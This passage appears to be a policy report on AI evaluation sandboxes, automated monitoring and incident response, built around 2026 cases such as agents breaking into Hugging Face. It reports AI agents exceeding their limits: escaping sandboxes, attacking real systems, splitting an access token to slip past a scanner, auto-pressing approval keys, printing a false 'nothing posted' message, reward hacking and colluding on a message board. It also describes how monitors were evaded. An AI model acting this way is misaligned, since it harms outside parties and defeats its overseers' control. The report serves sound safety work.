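Evaluators should keep the API key, which works like a password for access to the model, outside the sandbox. An agent that found the key could use the model outside the limits of the test. Stolen keys are also valuable to human attackers. METR disclosed that someone stole one of its keys for public models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), recommends that any credentials an agent receives expire quickly and be easy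 to revoke.

Evaluators should verify the sandbox's network configuration before every evaluation, because someone may change a setting between tests. The open connection at Irregular went unnoticed from January to July, although trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox would probably have revealed it in minutes. Requiring the check also makes it clear who is responsible, since the developer and the evaluator may each assume that the other has closed the connection.

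Checking a sandbox's configuration can reveal access that was left open, but not unknown software vulnerabilities like the one OpenAI's models had used to escape their sandbox. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses before the real test, first by analyzing the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally it sits inside a second sandbox. These precautions are necessary because this is the one test in which an agent succeeds by breaking its containment.

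Anthropic recommends testing the isolation at length when the evaluation will involve many runs. Suppose an agent would escape in one run out of 1,000. Ten trial runs would miss the problem 99% of the time, but an evaluation of 1,000 runs would have a 63% chance of at least one escape.

Evaluators should also confirm that the agent can solve the task. This is a safeguard as well as good test design, because if the target is offline or the task is impossible, an agent that keeps trying has only illegitimate routes left. Models in two of the three July incidents had trouble reaching their intended targets before they turned to real ones. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task.

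Anthropic later tested this directly in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems because the models' output correctly described the exercise as a simulation.

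The risk remains even when a task is solvable. Some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Giving the agent a way to report that a task is broken and end the run would also help. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

### Why instructions are better than assurances

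Under Anthropic's practices, every prompt should state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because the second sentence may be false. If it is, a model that finds a working connection has reason to conclude that the websites it reaches are simulated. Models at Irregular reasoned in much this way. The instruction still applies if the isolation fails, and it makes a breach easier to identify because reviewers can compare the model's actions with the rule without first working out what the model believed.

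The best evidence for this comes from Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They recreated the moment just before Mythos 5's most serious action in the AISI incident, using simulated tools so that nothing could reach the internet. The model was working from a summary of its earlier progress, to which the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the internet was real and that the person it was about to target had nothing to do with the test. Even with all 16, the model went ahead in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 samples.

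An explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than giving the model many facts, but it did not work every time. With only 25 samples, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. It might be lower in a real evaluation, where the instruction would normally be in the prompt and the model would see it before settling on a plan. In July, Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether, which now looks somewhat optimistic for Mythos 5.

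It is more plausible for Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the incident with the most serious impact. The model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the test network and the names matched. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

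An evaluation prompt needs to specify which actions an agent may take as well as which systems it may target. OpenAI says that AISI's prompt identified the networks the agents were supposed to attack and named several systems as off limits. The prompt did not specify what the agents could do with their internet access. An agent could interpret that omission as permission to use any outside service that might help it reach an approved target.

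The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026) now agrees that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The last of Anthropic's practices, continuous monitoring that can end a run, covers cases where both the environment and the instructions fail.

### What a sealed test can miss

Isolating an agent during an evaluation may lead testers to underestimate what it can do. A human attacker can look up documentation, download software and rent computers. If an agent could do the same after release but not during the evaluation, its score may be too low, and the developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. AISI allowed internet access to avoid this problem, which was a legitimate reason.

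But AISI mainly wanted the agents to download tools, which does not require access to the whole internet. Evaluators can put common tools in the sandbox beforehand, or allow connections only to a short list of sites. AISI was already using detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges, the simulated networks where it tests hacking ability. The controls have to distinguish between actions as well as sites. For example, people use GitHub, where the most serious attempt took place, both to get software and to work together, so an agent may need to download from it but does not need to post there.

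Isolation still makes an evaluation less realistic, because no list of approved sites will include everything a resourceful attacker might use, and a simulated person will not react exactly as a real one would. Evaluators should accept the limits of simulated people, because measuring how well an agent deceives people does not justify testing it on strangers. They could instead recruit volunteers, under the consent rules that apply to other research with people.

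Greater realism can also make a leak more dangerous. Test designers fill their simulated networks with realistic details, so a convincing target is not evidence that a model has left the exercise. The coincidence of names at Irregular made this problem worse. Designers can avoid such coincidences by using web addresses that internet standards reserve for testing, although an address ending in ".test" would make the exercise look less real.

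Results from an obviously artificial test can be hard to trust because the model may realize it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it recognized the simulation too often. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says nothing is real, since some models say the same in actual use.

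Anthropic allows for tests that need live internet access, and will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model acts outside its declared scope. AISI has also reversed its default, and staff must now justify internet access each time. A reasonable justification would name the result that a sealed test cannot produce and explain why a short list of approved sites would not be enough.

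## Automated monitoring during training, evaluation and internal use

An evaluator who lets an agent use the internet has to notice quickly when the agent does something it isn't allowed to do. Developers leave much of this work to automated monitors. They also use monitors during training, when a model attempts a huge number of tasks, and during internal use, when agents work on the company's own code and computers.

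### What a monitor reads and what a flag does

An agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. The action log shows the commands it ran and their results. Network traffic shows which outside systems it contacted, regardless of what the agent wrote about them.

The developer specifies what the monitor should look for. For a hacking exercise, the instructions should include the list of approved targets, because otherwise the monitor cannot distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one. The monitor gives each action or session a score or label and flags anything over a set threshold. Some checks need only a simple rule, such as flagging any connection to a public internet address from a sandbox that should have no internet access.

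A flag may block an action, end a run, alert a person or just add the record to a queue. OpenAI's rules require staff to pause a run if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Whether a monitor works can depend on what it reads. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the records of the intrusions it had disclosed in July 2026. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, which misled the monitor. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the internal research model, by contrast, the monitor caught the incident mainly because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The monitor flagged nothing in the commands and their results. Running the monitor twice,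 with and without the reasoning, would have caught both incidents at roughly double the cost.

### Blocking, full review and sampling

| Approach | Delay | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time blocking | Acts before the agent's action runs | High, and each false flag interrupts legitimate work | Every action on the systems where the developer has installed it |
| Full review afterwards | Minutes to months | High, unless a cheap first scan narrows the search | Every stored record |
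| Sampling afterwards | Minutes to months | Low | Only the chosen share of records |

A blocking monitor has to judge each action without knowing what comes next. It also uses a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth as much as the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

A later review can cover the whole session, and splitting it into stages can reduce the computing needed. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for further intrusions, a first scan selected only those with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then read the 9.2 million selected transcripts, about 2% of the total. The earliest intrusion had happened months before this review.

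Monitoring a random sample of records usually detects harmful behavior that recurs often, but it is likely to miss a single harmful act. For example, if a monitor reads a random 5% of records and recognizes 90% of the harmful ones it reads, it has a 4.5% chance of catching a harmful act that occurs once. If agents repeat the act 100 times, the chance of catching at least one instance is about 99%.

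Developers can combine these approaches. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the system that reviewed most employees' use of its models in April 2026. For the most common agent programs, one monitor checked all output that included reasoning. Elsewhere, it checked 5% of such output that showed signs of tool use. A second monitor also checked the model's input. It covered a quarter of the exchanges in which the common agent programs took an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and everything the first monitor flagged.

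Anthropic's case for reviewing internal use afterwards rests partly on the argument that a model that tried to sabotage the company once would probably try again, giving monitors more chances to catch it. If a model decided independently at each of many opportunities whether to attempt sabotage, the chance of it making exactly one attempt would be at most about 37%. This calculation supports the argument less than it appears to, because at the rate of attempts that maximizes this chance, the model would also make no attempts about 37% of the time. Of the cases in which it made any attempt, it would make only one in about 58%.

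### Why most flags can be false

Harmful behavior is rare, so most of a monitor's flags can be false, as most of the rib-fracture software's were. In a hypothetical example, agents produce 1,000,000 records, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful records and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. That produces 90 true flags and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, staff would need more than 420 hours to check them all.

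Now suppose a second monitor reviews the flags, discards 95% of the false ones and keeps 80% of the true ones.

| | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Harmful records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 90 | About 5,000 | 1.8% | 10 |
| After the second stage | 72 | About 250 | 22% | 28 |

Staff could check the remaining flags in about 27 hours, but the number of missed harmful records has nearly tripled. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the 5,000 flags staff would otherwise have checked. If they had time for only 500, chosen at random, they would have found about nine of the harmful records, so the second stage would help a great deal.

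The invented second stage resembles a real one. Anthropic reported that its main monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read, and that a second stage then removed 95% of those flags. Researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. To test the second stage, Anthropic planted five transcripts of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. With only five cases, the true share of such attacks that would reach them could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

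The second stage has also missed real incidents. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first monitor flagged both cases, but neither reached the researchers, probably because Anthropic had designed the second stage to look for more dangerous behavior, such as sabotage.

Detection rates also depend heavily on the test. The same main monitor caught every transcript in an artificial set showing dangerous or scheming behavior. On a harder public benchmark it caught 87%, but only 63% when Anthropic added a long stretch of harmless text before the bad behavior, and 32% with harmless text on both sides. A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways around the system, and the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy.

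Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find such weaknesses unless someone told it about them, so Anthropic left the details out of the public report. That may be true of Mythos Preview, but it is a poor reason to trust the same monitor with a more capable model.

### Rolling back training and repairing environments

Much of a model's training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. Developers call a task, with its tools and scoring, an environment. If a model can earn the reward by cheating, which is known as reward hacking, training makes it more likely to cheat again. Monitors can check environments before training for flaws that allow reward hacking, and can look for signs of it in the model's attempts.

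In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward that Anthropic had meant to encourage honesty. Staff returned to a copy saved before the model learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training. A rollback loses little training only if someone notices the problem early. Anthropic did not detect a tendency to reward hack in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training.

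Some of the behavior that monitoring found could have affected outsiders. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training for the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies it. In about 0.05% of attempts at a task, the model tried to get around network restrictions, reach the internet and download data that would give it a shortcut. It succeeded in about 0.01% of all task attempts, or about 100 in every million. In every case Anthropic saw, the model used the connection only to complete its task.

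By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned them to use only after they were repaired. Anthropic had already been reviewing environments automatically before and during training, so the number of faults suggests that those checks had fallen well behind.

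In some cases, the monitors correctly flagged an environment but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as false, so the flawed environment stayed in training for longer. These mistakes may happen partly because flawed environments are rare, so reviewers see many false flags and tend to expect another. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also have a second person check a random sample of dismissed flags to estimate how often reviewers are wrong.

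Anthropic had also tested part of its training monitor on known examples of cheating, or reward hacks. It detected about 90% of them often enough for staff to treat them as a severe problem. It was less reliable when a model completed only the part of a task that the scoring program would check, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. These cases are harder to spot because nothing in the transcript looks like a break-in or a deleted test.

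### The experiment with 80 exploitable environments

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also learn worse behavior, which would make reward hacking a more serious problem. To see what else a model might learn, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments. In each one, either a model had already cheated during training or a quality review had found a way to cheat.

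Anthropic then put the model in simulated situations, with another AI model producing the results of its actions so that it could not reach real systems. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated computers inside and outside the company. It tampered with the program that calculated its reward, and to satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making biological weapons. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. In the cybersecurity simulations, it behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

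Anthropic later reported that, in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face break-in, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 it had trained to reward hack attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. Eight other models, none trained this way, never did.

This comparison is good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to much more dangerous behavior. It does not show how much cheating is needed to cause that behavior, because the experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, while ordinary training mixes them with many sound ones. The effect may also depend on the model and the rest of its training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained only with reinforcement learning can learn to reward hack without becoming severely misaligned.

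Removing exploitable environments is not enough to make a model safe. Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, yet it had broken into a real company's systems during an evaluation. Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause of its incidents.

### Why training against a monitor can backfire

Penalizing a model whenever a monitor flags cheating can train the model to hide its cheating. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it will edit the tests, does so, and loses its reward when the monitor flags the attempt. It can avoid the penalty next time by solving the task honestly or by editing the tests without writing down the plan. Training strengthens whichever works, and on a hard task that may be concealment. The developer would then see fewer flags and could mistake this for better behavior.

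OpenAI reported in March 2025 that its reasoning models often stated openly that they meant to cheat, which made them easy to monitor. It also found that when it applied strong supervision directly to the reasoning, models could learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving.

A test by Anthropic shows how repeated feedback helps a model get past a monitor. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught, and told it to rewrite them to be harder to detect. With one attempt, it never got a hack below the threshold for a severe problem. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded for about 40% of the hacks. Reinforcement learning against a monitor would not reveal the monitor's reasoning in this way, but it could give the model far more than 50 tries.

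Anthropic uses its monitors only to find problems and does not include their output in the training reward. When a monitor finds a problem, staff look for the cause and fix the faulty environment, or write new training tasks that are unlike the situation in which the problem appeared.

Both companies have accidentally broken this separation. A technical error exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to the scoring programs in about 8% of its reinforcement learning attempts, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, in some training runs. It found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are hard to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading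 CoT during RL”* found OpenAI's evidence largely reassuring and estimated that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

Keeping a monitor's output out of the training reward may not protect the monitor completely. OpenAI describes "reward-seeking", in which a model works out what its grader will score highly and acts on that, and counts monitors as graders. A model that learned this habit from other graders could apply it to a monitor that had never affected its training.

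Blocking causes a similar problem during training. If a monitor ends every attempt in which the model probes its sandbox, those attempts receive no reward, which creates an incentive to probe less visibly. In August 2026 Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a blocking classifier modified to avoid rewarding evasion. It has not explained the modification. One option would be to leave blocked attempts out of the training data so that the model is not penalized for them, but undetected cheating would still be rewarded.

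### Ending a run during an evaluation

Developers can be less cautious about blocking in evaluations, because the model usually isn't trained on the result. Before the July disclosures, however, Anthropic monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time. For most of the others, it reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

In August it added a classifier to its internal evaluations to detect when an agent aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. When the classifier detects any of this behavior, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Under Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators, the monitor should also be given the scope of the exercise.

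Ending the task matters because an agent may get around a single block. Anthropic's coding product has an "auto mode" classifier that rejects a dangerous action, gives the agent a reason and lets it carry on. It prompts the user for a decision only after three rejections in a row. Anthropic tested this classifier on the records of the July incidents and found that it would have rejected 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a rejection, but Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route, which the classifier also rejected.

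The 7% figure shows how hard it is to monitor a hacking test. The research model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. The stricter filters on Anthropic's released models would have flagged more than 40% of the actions in each of these incidents, including many from before the models reached the internet, but they would also have stopped legitimate tests. The new classifier avoids this by looking for a breach of the sandbox instead of hacking in general. Anthropic says it reliably catches the behavior seen in the July incidents, which is to be expected because Anthropic built it in response to them.

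### A day of checks before staff use a model

Until 2026, Anthropic's employees could start using a new model as soon as its training results looked good enough. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour review before wider internal use. During the review, only a small group of testers could use the model, including in tools that let it act by itself.

Teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of employees' real requests to coding agents, looked for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research leaders then reviewed the findings. The model refused to help with the theft, and the teams found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing harmful goals. They recommended letting staff use the model.

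The review missed the most worrying behavior, which came to light only when staff used the model and monitors checked the records. After a block stopped one early version of the model from starting another agent without permission checks, it started one with normal checks and wrote a script that pressed the approval key automatically. Another early version, instructed to take only read-only actions, tried to post a comment on GitHub with a command that would have printed a false message saying that nothing had been posted. The model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, so a short test could easily include no such attempts.

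Anthropic gave three main reasons for the failure. Its automated tester had trouble simulating very long sessions, where the rarest and worst behavior tended to appear. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work the whole company would give the model. The short deadline also encouraged teams to look for obvious faults. A longer wait, such as the ten days or more that annawang proposes, would give testers more chances to see rare behavior, but they would still lack the variety of real work.

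Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) conclude in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that developers should rely less on tests before use and more on gradual access, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. The Mythos Preview case supports this, especially since some models behave differently when they recognize a test. But gradual access makes employees and the company's systems part of the test, so it is reasonable only if the monitor can stop dangerous actions as well as record them.

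### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and a limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring until OpenAI suspended their access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains the suspension.

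In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model as part of a public competition. It had been told to post the result only on OpenAI's internal Slack, but the competition's rules asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then posted the result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several competitors had already seen it and used the method. This seems to have caused no harm, but a leaked password or private file would have been just as hard to take back.

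In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's command contained an access token, a code that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in the text the scanner checked. It wrote in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

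OpenAI then built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

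OpenAI tested these changes by repeating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, though OpenAI gives no figures, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgment seems lenient in one case, where the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out, and the model might run it again on a machine that was responding normally.

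OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since. The pause was fairly easy because few people depended on the model. Letting the user decide whether to resume is convenient, but the user wants the task finished and may be too quick to dismiss a flag as a false alarm. For the most serious flags, someone with no stake in the task should make that decision.

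### Agents that no monitor covers

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the day after it published this account. That incident began in an evaluation, but OpenAI had built the new monitor for internal use. Anthropic had a similar gap because its monitoring system for employees' agents did not cover most evaluations.

Monitoring can also have gaps during internal use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of that name, describes an agent that followed outdated instructions and started other agents with permission checks switched off. No monitor covered these agents, and staff learned of them only after one had deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

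According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 that were meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026.

Detection rates do not account for agents that the monitor does not cover, because testers measure these rates on records that the monitor receives. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but covers only 80% of the agents, it catches about 72% overall, and less if the uncovered agents have the loosest permissions. A developer can look for uncovered agents by regularly comparing its monitoring records with a list of every agent that used its computers or called its models, since any agent that appears only on the list is running without a monitor.

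## Responding to an alert

An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI's on-call staff to unusual activity. The staff correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but let the evaluation continue.

### From a flag to a restart

After an alert, staff need to pause the activity, preserve the records, judge how serious the problem is, limit the damage, tell those affected, find the cause and decide whether to restart. Some of these steps can overlap, but the pause should come early because an agent can do more harm while staff discuss what it has already done.

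The person on duty needs the authority to pause a run at any hour without approval from anyone, including the team whose work it interrupts. Letting an unsafe run continue can harm outsiders, which is worse than losing some time and computing power to an unnecessary pause. If the tool is a medical chatbot, a nurse has to take over as soon as it is paused.

Responders should preserve records before cleaning up, since deleting an agent's accounts or rebuilding a machine can destroy evidence. They need the power to stop automatic deletion and to copy the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The team that ran the test should not be able to erase these copies.

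To judge an alert's severity, responders need to establish what the agent reached, whether it is still active and whether it crossed a boundary. Crossing a boundary is serious even if no harm followed. Responders should include a security specialist to assess the danger to the network and an expert on model behavior to assess what a break-in implies about the model, since either alone may miss what the other would notice. Someone who does not need the test to finish on time should make the final decision.

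Limiting the damage can mean revoking passwords, cutting network connections and removing programs the agent has installed. Security staff need authority to do this even on systems that other teams are using. A senior manager should also be able to warn outsiders before the company has all the facts, so that other affected companies can change their passwords immediately. In a clinical study, the investigator has to inform the participant's doctor and the ethics board.

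Finding the cause usually takes the longest, and investigators need training records as well as the incident logs. METR wants independent investigators to do this work. The Decoder reports that METR also sees value in ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how it influenced the behavior. These tests could be expensive for a large model, so they make most sense after a serious incident.

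Restarting should require more authority than pausing. One engineer can stop a run, but a group independent of the project should approve any restart, subject to written conditions. Fixing the weakness that the agent exploited is not enough if the agent is likely to look for another.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The models got past the isolation that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Agents that should have been working separately also exchanged messages through a shared internal service.

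The warning signs began during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. More agents added notes, and the service they used gradually became a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed unauthorized internet access. OpenAI has not explained what the team did with this information.

On 27 June a security tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but responders did not find evidence of this until July.

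Heavy use by the agents caused the service to fail late on 4 July. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July and found an unauthorized account and programs that agents had installed. They took the service offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had identified. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board.

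The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, described more than 17,000 automated actions, and said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been predicting. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

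OpenAI's next alert, about unusual activity involving internal accounts, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, just over five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to other systems, and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, and that the address of an OpenAI system had appeared in its investigation. The two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

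OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July, but shutting down the research model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving that model's family had stopped, yet on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version. A developer that wants to stop a model quickly needs an up-to-date list of every copy and where each one is running.

The conditions for restarting were much stricter than in early July. OpenAI now requires separate clearance for each type of work, with limits on network access and rules for prompts, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

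Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a group of states demanded a halt to the kind of testing that had led to the hack until OpenAI met their conditions.

### Why nobody connected the signals

One team at the company noticed the message board in May, and the company's security responders came across it again on 27 June. But the leaders handling the July outage, who were deciding whether to resume the tests, did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

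The June alert probably looked less alarming because the test was a hacking exercise, in which scanning a network is normal. Responders could therefore explain the activity without concluding that anything had gone wrong. They needed to ask whether the agents had permission to scan that particular network.

In July, staff treated the problem mainly as a fault in the shared service. Their repairs would have been reasonable against an ordinary program, but these agents could look for new weaknesses. The agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart.

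The delay may also have made the model more dangerous. The research model was in training during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during one of the model's training runs, and it believes that training reinforced the behavior. If someone had acted on the May sighting, OpenAI might have closed the leak before the model learned to use it.

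The evaluation's results contained another warning. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI could have reviewed the unsolved tasks before running them again. Removing all 198 would have made the test less useful, because solving a previously unsolved task is a sign that a model has gained a new ability.

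*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also found that impossible tasks were an important cause. During six days at OpenAI, the investigators found that agents looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

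Agents had found a way to produce the answers, but they mistakenly thought the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended method. According to Wijk and colleagues, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI says its version of the program did not check the method, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Once the agents could contact each other, those that had been cheating individually began to cheat together. Within hours of the first message on the new board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the main attack quickly took part, even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. Staff could have had a warning before the attack began if they had simply counted messages between agents that were supposed to be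 isolated.

The responders to the June alert had already confirmed that agents were communicating and moving around in ways nobody had intended. Warning signals are easier to connect afterward than among hundreds of false alarms, but that does little to excuse the response in this case. OpenAI now says some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and that weak escalation contributed to the incident.

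Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response, so the public account of the missed warnings comes mostly from the company. A lawsuit may reveal more. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. The complaint also alleges that company officials told the attorney general's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has investigated and disclosed the incident extensively. No court has ruled on the allegations.

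If the figure of 80 is accurate, staff may have come to see such events as a routine part of testing. Each would also have been a chance to discover, before anyone outside the company was affected, that agents were getting around their limits.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has connected the monitors that read its models' reasoning to an alert system. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages people at any hour, and whoever responds can end the experiment.

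Once paged, staff have another 30 minutes to prove that the flag is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building tools that could stop every evaluation of a particular type at once, and software that would end a run if nobody answered the page.

The most useful change is that uncertainty is now enough to require a pause. In June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule would probably have stopped that run if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, since the responders knew that the activity was real.

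That condition could allow the same mistake. The June alert came from a network security tool, while OpenAI describes the paging rule when discussing its monitors of model reasoning. OpenAI should apply the rule to severe alerts from either source. It should also define a "false" alert as one where the agent did not cross a boundary, so that staff cannot clear a flag merely because the action seems normal for a hacking test.

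Even if staff meet both limits, an agent could keep running for up to an hour after detection. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first extracting private data from one of its servers. A pause after an hour would have been too late to prevent that, but it could have prevented most of the intrusion over the next two days. For clear breaches, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed sandbox, software should stop the run immediately, as Anthropic's new classifier does.

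OpenAI has not published how often the system pages staff about harmless activity. The company could check whether false alarms are making responders careless by sending them occasional simulated incidents and measuring how many responders pause the activity in time.

The August report also promised to specify who can pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. In June and July, these decisions went wrong or came late. Naming the people matters as much as the time limit, because a responder who is unsure of their authority may spend the 30 minutes looking for someone to ask.

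### Would the new monitors have prevented the break-in?

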